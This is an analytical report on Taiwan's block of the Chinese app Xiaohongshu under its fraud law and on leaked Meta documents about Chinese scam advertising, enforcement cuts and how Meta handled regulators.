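Taiwanese officials asked TikTok and Meta to remove particular videos and accounts, but they blocked the Chinese app Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) entirely. On 4 December 2025 the Ministry of the Interior ordered internet providers to block it for a year, after police linked it to 1,706 fraud cases. On 30 November 2026, three days before the order would have lapsed, the ministry said the block would continue indefinitely, according to AFP's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026).

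Xiaohongshu is a Shanghai app that more than three million people in Taiwan used, largely for tips on make-up, travel and shopping. It had far fewer users there than Facebook (17.3 million) or YouTube (18.1 million). TikTok also has a Chinese owner and remains available in Taiwan, so Chinese ownership alone cannot explain the block.

### Article 42 and the emergency

The block works through the domain name system, which turns a service's name into the numerical address of its servers. The ministry told providers to use response policy zones, the Taipei Times reported. These are lists of names that a provider's server refuses to look up normally, so the app shows a loading screen. Users can get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country, or by choosing a different name server. heise online's *Taiwan blocks popular Chinese lifestyle app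 RedNote after fraud allegations* describes a test in which the app still worked. Ma Shih-yuan, the deputy interior minister, said Taiwan had chosen a milder approach than China's complete bans by making the app less convenient to use, according to Focus Taiwan.

The ministry relied on Article 42 of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which 總統府 (2024), Taiwan's Presidential Office, published in its gazette on 31 July 2024. In an urgent case, if the authorities responsible for an industry and the police think they must act at once to keep the public away from fraudulent websites, they may order providers to stop resolving a site's name or to restrict access to it. The article sets no time limit and requires no approval from a court or a panel of experts. Seven weeks after the order, the legislature's amendment took effect and replaced "and" with "or", so the amended article clearly lets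 either the industry authorities or the police act alone.

The Act also provides a slower way to block a platform. Under Article 39, the digital ministry can fine an advertising platform that fails to appoint a local representative. In serious cases the fine can reach NT$100 million (about US$3 million), and the ministry can convene an expert panel and order providers to block the platform. But these rules apply only to advertising platforms above a certain size. According to Global Compliance News, the ministry designated four foreign operators in September 2024: Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging app LINE.

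Liang Wen-chieh, deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles policy towards China, told reporters that the main reason for the block was Xiaohongshu's lack of a legal representative, the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported. Article 29 requires foreign advertising platforms without an office in Taiwan to appoint one. But Xiaohongshu wasn't on the ministry's first list, and if the ministry never added it, it is doubtful that the duty applied. Article 42 avoids this problem because it requires an emergency and doesn't mention representatives.

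Focus Taiwan reported police figures of 950 fraud cases with losses of NT$132.9 million in 2024, and 756 cases with losses of NT$114.77 million in the first eleven months of 2025. The monthly average fell from 79 cases to 69, and from NT$11.1 million in losses to NT$10.4 million, which does not look much like an emergency. The two periods together account for the 1,706 cases and NT$247.68 million (US$7.9 million) in losses reported in The Standard's *Taiwan to ban China's Xiaohongshu app for one year on fraud concerns* (2025). *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance* (Chen, 2025) describes a sharp upward trend, but only because it mistakes the 2024 losses for the total of both years.

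### The unanswered letters

On 14 October 2025 the government wrote to the app's owner, Xingin Information Technology in Shanghai, through the Straits Exchange Foundation, which handles Taiwan's dealings with China in the absence of official relations. The government asked the company to propose specific improvements, accept the jurisdiction of Republic of China law and reply within 20 days, according to a CNA report quoted on Cofacts. The company did not reply. In August 2026 the interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, said her ministry had sent another registered letter and that the owner had ignored every request for a representative, as 三立新聞網's *中國小紅書遭封鎖後詐騙數下降80%* (2026) reports.

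Xingin may have stayed silent because it was asked to accept Taiwan's jurisdiction. Taiwan's official name is the Republic of China, and Beijing does not recognise that such a state exists, so a Shanghai company that accepted its laws in writing could expect trouble at home. TikTok probably found it easier to appoint someone in Taiwan, because its Singapore headquarters could do so without a mainland company signing anything. This is a guess, because Xingin has not explained its silence. Chen adds that the government has published few details of its attempts to contact the company.

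Xingin's silence affected the police most. Article 37 of the Act gives advertising platforms, online shops and game companies three days to hand over user records that investigators request, but the police in Taipei could not make Xingin comply. The Act lets officials serve documents on a platform that has no representative by posting a public notice, which takes effect the next day, but they cannot identify a scammer this way.

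The ministry also argued that Xiaohongshu had failed all 15 indicators in a government cybersecurity test. Those indicators cover data collection and privacy, not scams. The day before the block, the digital ministry had warned about security risks in five Chinese apps: Xiaohongshu, Douyin, Weibo, WeChat and the file-storage service Baidu Wangpan. The interior ministry blocked only Xiaohongshu, which suggests that poor security was a supporting argument and not the trigger.

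### Three sets of figures on the block's effect

Officials have published three comparisons of fraud on the app before and after the block.

| Who gave the figures | Period | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior minister, 19 August 2026 | Since December 2025 | Down 80% | Down 55% |
| Mainland Affairs Council, 27 August 2026 | About 8 months | From 525 to 145, down 72% | From NT$99 million to just over NT$33 million, down about 66% |
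| Interior ministry, 30 November 2026 | 11 months before and after | Down 77.2% | From over NT$125 million to over NT$35 million, down 71.5% |

The two August announcements conflict. The minister's 80% fall, applied to the council's 525 cases, would have left 105, not 145, and her 55% fall in losses would have left about NT$45 million. She may have used a different period, perhaps one in which a single victim lost a great deal. She gave percentages without counts on a radio programme, according to Focus Taiwan's *中国「小紅書」アクセス遮断から8カ月 関連詐欺被害は件数・金額とも大幅減／台湾* (2026). The council's figures, from 三立新聞網's *小紅書再禁1年* (2026), are easier to check. They work out to 66 cases a month before the block, close to the 69 a month that police had reported for 2025.

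The November figures contain a discrepancy. The ministry put losses in the eleven months before the block at over NT$125 million, but police had earlier reported NT$114.77 million for almost exactly the same period. Late reports from victims could explain the difference of roughly NT$10 million.

Late reporting would also make the fall look larger than it was, because some people defrauded in autumn 2026 had probably not yet told the police. Losses since the block totalled just over NT$33 million after eight months and just over NT$35 million after eleven. If officials counted the same way both times, losses averaged about NT$4 million a month over the first eight months but came to only about NT$2 million in total over the next three. Either the remaining users had become much more careful or many reports had yet to arrive.

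Even so, the block almost certainly eliminated most of the fraud on Xiaohongshu. All three comparisons show that most of it disappeared, and the slight decline before December 2025 was far too small to explain the drop.

### Whether the scammers moved elsewhere

A closed shop has no shoplifters, and nobody would take that as proof that theft had fallen. If d is the share of the lost cases that reappeared on other platforms, then:

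Fraud prevented = fall in cases on Xiaohongshu × (1 − d)

The council's figures show a fall of 380 cases. The block prevented 380 frauds in eight months if none of them moved to other platforms, but it prevented no frauds if they all did. The official comparisons cover only Xiaohongshu, so they give no estimate of how many moved.

There are reasons to think d was fairly high. Focus Taiwan's *756 fraud cases found on Xiaohongshu in 2025* (2025) lists the most common types of fraud on the app. Fake online auctions accounted for 283 cases and instalment scams for 196. In an instalment scam, the fraudster typically poses as a shop or bank, claims that a purchase has created unwanted repayments, and talks the victim through "cancelling" them. Neither type of fraud depends on features specific to Xiaohongshu, and someone running fake auctions can quickly list the same goods on Facebook or Threads.

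However, some victims may have shopped less online or moved to sites with better buyer protection. Fraudsters also lose their followers and reviews when they switch platforms.

National totals would not show whether the fraud moved to other platforms, because Xiaohongshu's share was so small. *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by the legal scholars Yinn-ching Lu and Shao-Kai Yang, compares Xiaohongshu's 1,706 cases in two years with Facebook's 22,015 in a single month. If all 380 missing cases had moved to Facebook, they would have raised its monthly count by about 48, or 0.2%.

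The comparison with Facebook overstates the difference, though. The 22,015 Facebook reports come from a government website where people report suspected scams, whereas the 1,706 for Xiaohongshu are police cases with recorded losses. One scam advertisement might draw dozens of reports and no victims. Facebook also has almost six times as many users in Taiwan. Per million users, it had about 1,270 reports that month, compared with about 25 police cases a month on Xiaohongshu. If one in fifty Facebook reports corresponded to a police case, the two platforms would have been about equally risky for the average user.

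A proper test of whether scammers moved to other platforms would count fake auctions and instalment scams on Threads, Instagram and Taiwanese shopping sites before and after December 2025. If these scams increased faster than types of fraud that were rare on Xiaohongshu, the scammers had probably moved.

### How Meta, Google, LINE and TikTok comply

Besides appointing a representative, the four designated companies must verify who places and pays for advertisements, publish an annual report on fraud prevention, and remove scam advertisements by the deadline in an official notice. A platform that knows an advertisement is fraudulent and fails to act shares liability for the victims' losses. This liability could cost more than the fines, which are small compared with what Meta reportedly earns from scam advertising worldwide.

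Ma said all four have cooperated but did not go into detail. Chen describes "Green Channels" through which the companies and the police exchange information quickly. He also points out that TikTok complied although its owner is Chinese. TikTok's compliance makes it hard to argue that Chinese companies as such cannot or will not obey Taiwan's fraud law.

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026), Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan on its own initiative between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, and disabled more than 40,000 accounts that had placed fraudulent ones. Google reported blocking or removing 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, but that figure is worldwide and covers every kind of rule-breaking. TikTok said its methods include automated detection, user reports and labels on AI-generated content.

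Meta's total for Taiwan averages about 380,000 advertisements a month. Over a year, that would be roughly 3% of the 159 million that Meta says it removed globally in 2025, although well under 1% of Facebook's users live in Taiwan. Perhaps the law has made Meta more diligent there, or perhaps fraudsters find Taiwan unusually profitable. Meta may also have counted differently in the two figures, and like any removal count, the total doesn't show how many people saw the advertisements before they were removed.

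### AI-generated scams in the fraud figures

Article 31 of the Act requires platforms to disclose when an advertisement uses a person's image made with deepfake technology or generated by AI.

The fraud figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not. Police classified the Xiaohongshu cases by the story the fraudster told, and the published types include no AI category. Meta's figure of 10.9 million likewise covers scam advertisements of all kinds.

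AI would have been most useful in two types of scam: fake investments, with 51 of the 756 cases in 2025, and false identities, usually used to start a romance, with 43. A cloned celebrity or an invented girlfriend suits these scams, whereas a fake auction needs only a stolen product photograph. The two types make up 12% of the cases, but the share that involved AI could be higher or lower, because some auction scams may have used AI-written messages or generated product pictures, and many romance scams still rely on real photographs of strangers. The case provides some evidence of how Taiwan deals with foreign platforms, but very little about synthetic media.

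### Constitutional objections

Lu and Yang accept that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim and that the ban does not single out any opinion. But they argue that Taiwan's constitution protects the right to receive information, so the measure must fit its purpose, restrict speech only incidentally and leave people adequate alternatives. They think the ban fails all three tests. It cuts users off from many honest posts to stop a few hundred frauds, while platforms with more fraud stay open. They also consider its one-year length arbitrary. Because people in mainland China cannot use Facebook or Instagram, Xiaohongshu was one of the few places where ordinary Taiwanese and mainlanders met.

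The point about alternatives is somewhat overstated, since Taiwan did not block Douyin, Weibo or WeChat, and users can still reach Xiaohongshu through a VPN. The objection to the length of the ban has become stronger. Lu and Yang wanted a shorter block with clear conditions for lifting it. In mid-November 2026, 三立新聞網 reported that the government had still not published what Xiaohongshu must do to be unblocked. Two weeks later, the government made the block indefinite. A shorter ban might not have moved a company that ignored letters for over a year, but publishing conditions would have had no downside for the government.

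They also doubt that Article 42 authorises a year-long ban. The text clearly allows the authorities to block a site, but it is less clear that an app where most people discuss cosmetics and travel is a "fraudulent website", or that an emergency can last indefinitely. Opponents made similar objections at the time, and Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the opposition KMT, called the plan censorship (Reuters, *Taiwan opposition says ban of China's Rednote app is censorship*, 2025).

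Chen suspects that the fraud law was a substitute for a general law on online platforms, which the government proposed in 2022 and dropped after a public backlash over the powers it would have given officials. That proposal was modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. Almost everyone opposes fraud, so laws against it pass more easily. But some officials also worried that lifestyle posts from China would gradually make young Taiwanese think less of democracy, which an anti-fraud law could not openly address.

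### Beijing's objection

China's Taiwan Affairs Office called the block political manipulation and accused the ruling DPP of double standards, according to the title of Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities' crude ban on Xiaohongshu*. In August 2026 the office added that the DPP had made up the fraud figures and was taking away young people's freedom to use social media. 三立新聞網 reported that the Mainland Affairs Council replied that the measure was about fraud and did not target any country, and advised Beijing to improve its own internet freedom first.

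The charge of double standards has some merit if one considers only the number of scams, since Facebook has far more and remains open. It is much weaker if the standard is whether the company responds to the police. Beijing offered no evidence that the figures were invented. Their small inconsistencies look more like officials using different periods than fabrication, since someone inventing the figures would presumably have made them agree.

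Chinese state media came close to confirming the worry Chen describes. Global Times' *Why does Xiaohongshu, an app for pet videos and life tips* (2026) quoted a Chinese expert who said the DPP feared the app because it could pierce the party's "information bubble" and challenge its account of the mainland among young people. This shows that some people in China think the app is politically useful, but it is not evidence that anyone adjusted the app for that purpose.

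### State influence or an unreachable owner

The evidence favours the explanation that Xiaohongshu's owner was beyond the reach of Taiwanese law. Nobody has produced evidence that Beijing told the company to tolerate fraud against Taiwanese users, and it is hard to see what Beijing would gain from scams such as fake handbag auctions. Officials complained mostly that the company would not answer letters, appoint a representative or hand over records. An owner in any country that lacks working legal cooperation with Taiwan could have caused the same problems.

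China's power over the company may still have played a part. Taiwan cannot ask a Shanghai court to enforce its orders, and Beijing did nothing to make Xingin cooperate. If the company kept quiet because acknowledging Taiwan's laws would have been dangerous at home, then Beijing influenced the outcome without giving an order or having any interest in the scams. Evidence that Chinese officials stopped Xingin from sending a reply it had drafted would make state influence the better explanation. So would a finding that Xingin cooperates readily with police in countries whose governments Beijing recognises.

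Blocking an app reduces fraud on it whatever the owner's reasons for ignoring the police, so the fall in cases does not settle the matter. The extension came two days after Taiwan's local elections, but this timing is weak evidence because the first order was about to expire anyway. The deepfakes from that campaign had spread on platforms that Taiwan left open.

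## Chinese scam advertising on Meta's platforms

Taiwan could not reach Xiaohongshu's owner because the company was in Shanghai. Meta is in California, but many of the fraudsters who advertise on its platforms are in China. Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers, who use its platforms to advertise to foreigners, grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. If Beijing has leverage over what people see on an American platform, it most likely comes from this revenue.

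Most of what outsiders know about this advertising comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in four articles in November and December 2025, which The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted. Reuters chose what to quote, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the selection distorted the company's approach to fraud.

### The agencies between Meta and the advertiser

In most of the world, a business opens its own account and buys advertisements directly from Meta. Businesses in China cannot easily do this because China blocks Meta's platforms, so Meta relies on 11 large Chinese agencies. It pays them a commission of about 10% to find customers and run their advertisements from "agency accounts". The large agencies let smaller ones use these accounts, and the smaller agencies deal with the advertisers. There may therefore be two companies between Meta and the person paying, and Meta often does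 not know who that person is.

The fraud came mostly from small and medium-sized firms that the agencies had recruited. Meta's staff did not blame the best-known Chinese advertisers, the online retailers Shein and Temu, which in July 2024 were Meta's largest advertisers worldwide and together spent $17 million a day.

Agency accounts also had a protection that Meta staff called "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". Meta's automated systems often shut down an ordinary advertiser's advertisement as soon as they flag it, but a flagged advertisement from a top agency's account stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. One Meta document described the extra time as "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". In the exposure formula, the delay raises f, the share of views that occur before the platform acts.

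Such a rule has a legitimate purpose, because automated systems make mistakes and wrongly blocking a big retailer is expensive. But the protection belonged to the agency's account, so it also covered anyone who rented the account. Yinolink, an official Meta partner, promised customers an 80% lower chance of suspension than with other agents.

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested how easy it was to rent an advertising account. He told three small resellers, in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia, that he wanted to run banned cryptocurrency advertisements. All three accepted, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less and a slightly higher commission. Two of the accounts they gave him traced back to GatherOne and Cheetah Mobile, both leading Chinese partners of Meta. His advertisements, which promised a return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe,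 India and Brazil. He planned to spend only about $300, so the test shows that advertisers could run banned advertisements through resellers, but not how many did. Stone said that Meta forbids its Chinese partners to work with foreign resellers, and the company took down the public directory that had listed two of the three resellers.

Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide in 2024, although Meta had found that more than half of the company's advertisements broke the rules on deception. Meta charged the company more instead of banning it. Reuters later went to the company's listed address and found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing. Meta said it had since cut ties with the company.

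### From 19% to 9% and back to 16%

In 2024 Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. They called China the top "Scam Exporting Nation" and believed that fraud on Meta's platforms fell worldwide during China's October holiday week.

Meta set up a team to deal with Chinese advertisers, and the share fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, the team was told to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, let in new Chinese agencies again and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

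The dollar amounts in this table apply each share to Meta's Chinese revenue for 2024.

| When | Share of Chinese revenue from banned advertisements | Amount per year | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the team's work | 19% | $3.5 billion | Ordinary |
| End of 2024 | 9% | $1.7 billion | Dedicated team |
| Mid-2025 | 16% | $2.9 billion | Team disbanded |

Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said. But in February 2025 Meta's managers wrote that they would stop trying to bring Chinese advertisements into line with the rest of the world and merely "maintain the % of global harm" from China, which is hard to reconcile with redoubling efforts there. Stone said Meta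 wanted to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

Managers gave up a goal that had been within reach. Meta estimated that 10.1% of its total 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, came from scams and other banned advertisements. Outside China, the figure was roughly $13 billion out of $146 billion in revenue, or about 9%. The team had therefore cut the banned share of Chinese advertising revenue to about the level elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because Stone says the 10.1% estimate wrongly included many legitimate advertisements. On these figures, more than three-quarters of the revenue from banned advertisements came from outside China.

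The agencies that Meta let back in explain little of the rebound. Meta stopped approving new Chinese agencies in 2023 because of the harm they caused. Lifting that freeze restored about 4,000 small agencies, according to Lazarus (2025) in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*. They brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from advertisements that broke Meta's rules. That half was less than 1% of Meta's Chinese revenue, while the rebound was seven percentage points. Unless the new agencies grew very quickly, most of the banned advertisements came back through agencies that had never lost access. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because the new agencies behaved badly.

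Revenue appears repeatedly in the documents as the reason for limiting enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers were not to take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, though Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. Returning China's figure from 16% to 9% would have cost about $640 million every six months, nearly five times as much. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month, with over 75% of the spending under agency protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts that made up a tenth of the total. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

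In 2024 Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so much banned advertising. The consultants concluded that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were fostering systemic corruption in the market. Fraudsters could buy accounts easily and had little fear of getting caught.

Meta's general defence, given by Stone, is that its systems blocked or removed 46 million advertisements from Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. This figure is not enough to judge Meta's enforcement without the number of advertisements that got through. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that if a company measures violation rates by partner, it can simply drop the worst ones.

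### Fake celebrities, fake papers and Meta's own AI

Propellerfish found that fraudsters used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked who they were. Scammers also use AI to make the advertisements. Japanese regulators complained in 2024 about fake celebrity endorsements created with AI. In 2025 scammers ran Instagram advertisements with AI-generated videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, a well-known Goldman Sachs strategist, to lure small investors into WhatsApp groups, though Lazarus does not say where those scammers were.

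Meta sued advertisers in China, Brazil and Vietnam on 26 February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Meta says the defendants in China used celeb-bait, advertisements that misuse a famous person's image. Engadget's *Meta rolls out new features for scam protection* adds that the Brazilian and Chinese schemes used deepfakes as well as ordinary images to promote dubious products and investments. Meta also sent warning letters to eight consultants, identified by PPC Land as former Meta partners, who sold ways to evade its enforcement.

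Some of the AI used in these advertisements is Meta's own. When Horwitz set up his fake investment scheme, a feature called Advantage+ offered ten alternative versions of his advertisement with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system", a claim that Horwitz had not made and that Reuters' rules forbade him to make. Meta also offered to test all ten and spend his budget on whichever worked best. Horwitz declined, but a real fraudster would presumably accept and get better advertisements without hiring anyone.

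Other Chinese advertisers sell AI tools. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* traced thousands of Facebook and Instagram advertisements for "nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, to GatherOne. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) puts the number at about 7,600. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, later found at least 11,000 nudify advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2026 but could link only about 40 to GatherOne, by matching similar names. That method would miss any GatherOne customer that advertised under its own name, so 40 is a minimum. More than half of the advertisements in Indicator's sample promoted sites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

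Nobody has published the share of Chinese scam advertisements that use AI, and the available evidence does not support even a rough estimate. Meta breaks down its percentages by the rule an advertisement violates, not by how it was made. Many scams do not need AI. The 146 examples that Singapore police gave Meta in 2024 included designer goods at 80% off, fake concert tickets and job advertisements from scammers posing as major technology companies. The share also depends on what counts as using AI. Deepfakes of famous people may be a small minority, while advertisements with some AI-written text or AI-made pictures could already be the majority, since Meta routinely offers these tools to advertisers.

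### How Meta dealt with regulators

Most governments that worry about scam advertisements want Meta to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could cut its revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $8 billion a year at 2024 levels. Its staff knew that these checks reduce fraud and thought they could introduce them in any country in under six weeks, but the company chose to wait until a law required them.

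Japanese officials were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, to see how many scams they could find. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. They wrote that the aim was to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, the staff found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta had feared.

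Stone called it disingenuous to see the removals as misleading, because Meta deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect some people, but they also meant that the searches no longer gave a fair sample of the advertisements still running. If 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the usual searches find 300 of them, deleting those 300 reduces the total by only 3%, but an official who repeats the searches will find none and may conclude that the problem is solved.

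Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil, Thailand and elsewhere. The playbook advised staff to offer voluntary advertiser verification a year before a country was likely to legislate, and to ask for time to see whether it worked. Six months later, staff would require verification only for new and risky advertisers. If a country made verification compulsory anyway, staff were to ask for an extension.

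In 2025, Hong Kong's financial regulators settled for a voluntary charter that Meta helped to draft. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final text created no new commitments. The regulators said they had no power to impose verification themselves. In Singapore, police reported in 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram, and the government made verification compulsory.

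### What verification did

The effects are clearest in Taiwan. Regulators there first ordered checks on financial advertisers, then extended them to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, so Meta complied.

Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's rules on false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because Meta measured the immediate effect of verification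 on scams in general, while the ministry counted two kinds of scam over a longer period. During that period, the ministry also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a site where the public could report scams.

Meta's tests also showed where fraudulent advertising on its own platforms goes when it is stopped in one country, a question the Xiaohongshu block left open. An advertiser often targets several countries with one budget. If Meta stops showing the advertisement in Taiwan, its system automatically spends the money on showing it more often in the other countries. A document from March 2025 recorded that revenue had moved to "the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move with it. Meta recovered much of the income it would otherwise have lost.

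Meta's experiments are strong evidence that a host state's law matters. With the same advertisers and the same platform owner, scams fell where the law was strict and rose elsewhere. Horwitz encountered this as an advertiser in 2025, when Meta's advertising tools would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore for his fake investment scheme.

Meta's verification of Chinese advertising agencies has limits. The newly approved agencies whose advertisements broke the rules half the time had all passed Meta's checks. These checks establish who the agency is, but its customer may still be a fraudster, possibly with AI-forged papers.

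### Policy changes, lawsuits and inquiries in 2026

In March 2026 Meta said it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from businesses it considers low-risk, PPC Land reported. Meta had cancelled a similar announcement the year before. Because the target is based on revenue, many small advertisers could stay unverified. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that a Meta policy director told Turkish media on 19 November that 50% of the company's advertisers were verified.

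By April, people and companies in the United States, Australia and Britain had sued Meta over scam advertisements, including deepfake endorsements and a $500 million share fraud (The Next Web, *Meta projected $16 billion in scam ad revenue*, 2026). In May, Santa Clara County in California sued too, accusing Meta of tolerating the fraud and letting middlemen sell accounts with protection against enforcement (The Next Web, *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). The alleged role of these middlemen closely matches the Chinese agency system. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the suit relied on a Reuters report that distorted its motives. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. Meta called the case unfounded and complained that the attorney general had refused to discuss its protections (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance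 for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

Both suits emphasize Meta's alleged role in making the advertisements. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026) reports the county's allegation that Meta's AI tools generate and test thousands of variations. The state alleges that Meta helped "create, refine, and distribute" the advertisements, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The plaintiffs probably present Meta as a co-author because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish.

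Meta changed its terms a week after the Rhode Island suit. Since 30 October, advertisers have been solely responsible for the edits that Meta's AI makes to their advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). The new terms give honest businesses reason to read them carefully, but they are unlikely to worry companies registered at nonexistent addresses.

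Meta has also argued in court that it never promised perfect safety. In a September filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), it called preventing every misleading ad an "impossible task". That is true, but the plaintiffs' stronger complaint is that Meta stopped using methods that worked.

On 3 December, after an investigation that began in 2024, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission found that millions of these advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. It singled out AI-generated impersonations of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment, and asked for better checks on who is behind each advertisement. Its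 announcement does not mention China. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and cited its removal of 159 million scam advertisements, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

The European Commission can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or over $12 billion. In 2024 Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion and noted that the riskiest scam advertisements alone earned $3.5 billion every six months. On those figures, paying fines was cheaper than enforcing the rules, but a fine near the European maximum would make enforcement cheaper.

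### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on global public policy at Facebook until 2017, is the main witness on whether Meta also restricted political posts to please Beijing. She testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in April 2025.

She told senators that Facebook had worked closely with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools while it was trying to get into the Chinese market. One tool counted views and sent any post with more than 10,000 to a "chief editor" for review. She said that Facebook had also activated these counters in Hong Kong and Taiwan. She also alleged that Facebook had removed the account of Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman in New York who attacked the party's leaders, under pressure from Beijing. (An American jury later convicted Guo of defrauding his followers.)

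Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for years and that the company does not operate its services there today.

Other evidence supports part of her account. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that Facebook had built a censorship system for China, and Reuters has seen an internal document from the period describing a system that would have let the Chinese government moderate Chinese users' posts directly. Meta has replied that it does not operate in China, but it could still have built such a system.

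The claims about people outside China matter more here, but they are less certain. Sending popular posts to a reviewer is an ordinary safety measure that TikTok also uses, so its significance depends on what the reviewers in Taiwan and Hong Kong removed, and nobody has published a list. Facebook said at the time that it had acted against Guo for publishing other people's personal information. Wynn-Williams was under oath and in a position to know, but Meta had dismissed her, and she had just published a memoir about the company.

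Her evidence also ends in 2017, when Meta still hoped to enter China. More recently, Meta has taken some actions Beijing would not welcome. It removed the Threads accounts that Taiwanese officials reported before the 2026 elections, and it publicly said that a network attacking Taiwan's ruling party originated in China.

### Beijing's part in the scams

Nobody has produced an order, request or threat from a Chinese official about Meta's scam advertisements. The documents give commercial reasons for the decisions, sometimes explicitly, and Meta applied the same reasoning elsewhere when it capped the cost of enforcement worldwide and resisted verification in Japan and Europe, where Beijing had no say. The protection of agency accounts did favour Chinese advertisers, but it arose because Meta cannot deal directly with customers in China and sells advertisements there through agencies.

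It is also unclear why Beijing would object to a crackdown. Meta stood to lose perhaps $1.3 billion a year by keeping Chinese violations at 9%, but the honest exporters who provide most of the revenue would have kept advertising. If the Chinese government cared about those exporters, it might even have preferred fewer scams associated with China.

China's government contributed by leaving the fraudsters alone. Propellerfish concluded that it "does not interfere when violations target overseas audiences", so the people placing the advertisements ran little risk at home. Chinese authorities did not answer Reuters' questions about this. Failing to police fraud against foreigners is a kind of policy, and it affects what people in other countries see. But it would have the same effect on any platform that sold advertisements in China, whoever owned it.

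TikTok and Google, like Meta, sell advertising in China through similar networks of agencies. Propellerfish's consultants found that would-be abusers considered Meta's enforcement inconsistent and TikTok's "stricter", and that Google demanded thorough identity checks. This suggests that the Chinese-owned platform was tougher on Chinese scammers than the American one, which is evidence against the idea that a platform's home state determines how it treats that state's fraudsters. However, the consultants described TikTok's reputation, without violation rates to confirm it, and ByteDance, as a Chinese company, may find it easier to check other Chinese companies.

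Revenue cannot be the whole explanation, because Google and TikTok also earned money from Chinese advertisers. Meta had more lenient rules than they did, and kept them after its own team had shown that stricter enforcement worked. A record of a Chinese official complaining to Meta about the 2024 crackdown would make Beijing's influence a much better explanation. The first thing to check would be what Zuckerberg told the China team.

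## TikTok and X under European Union law

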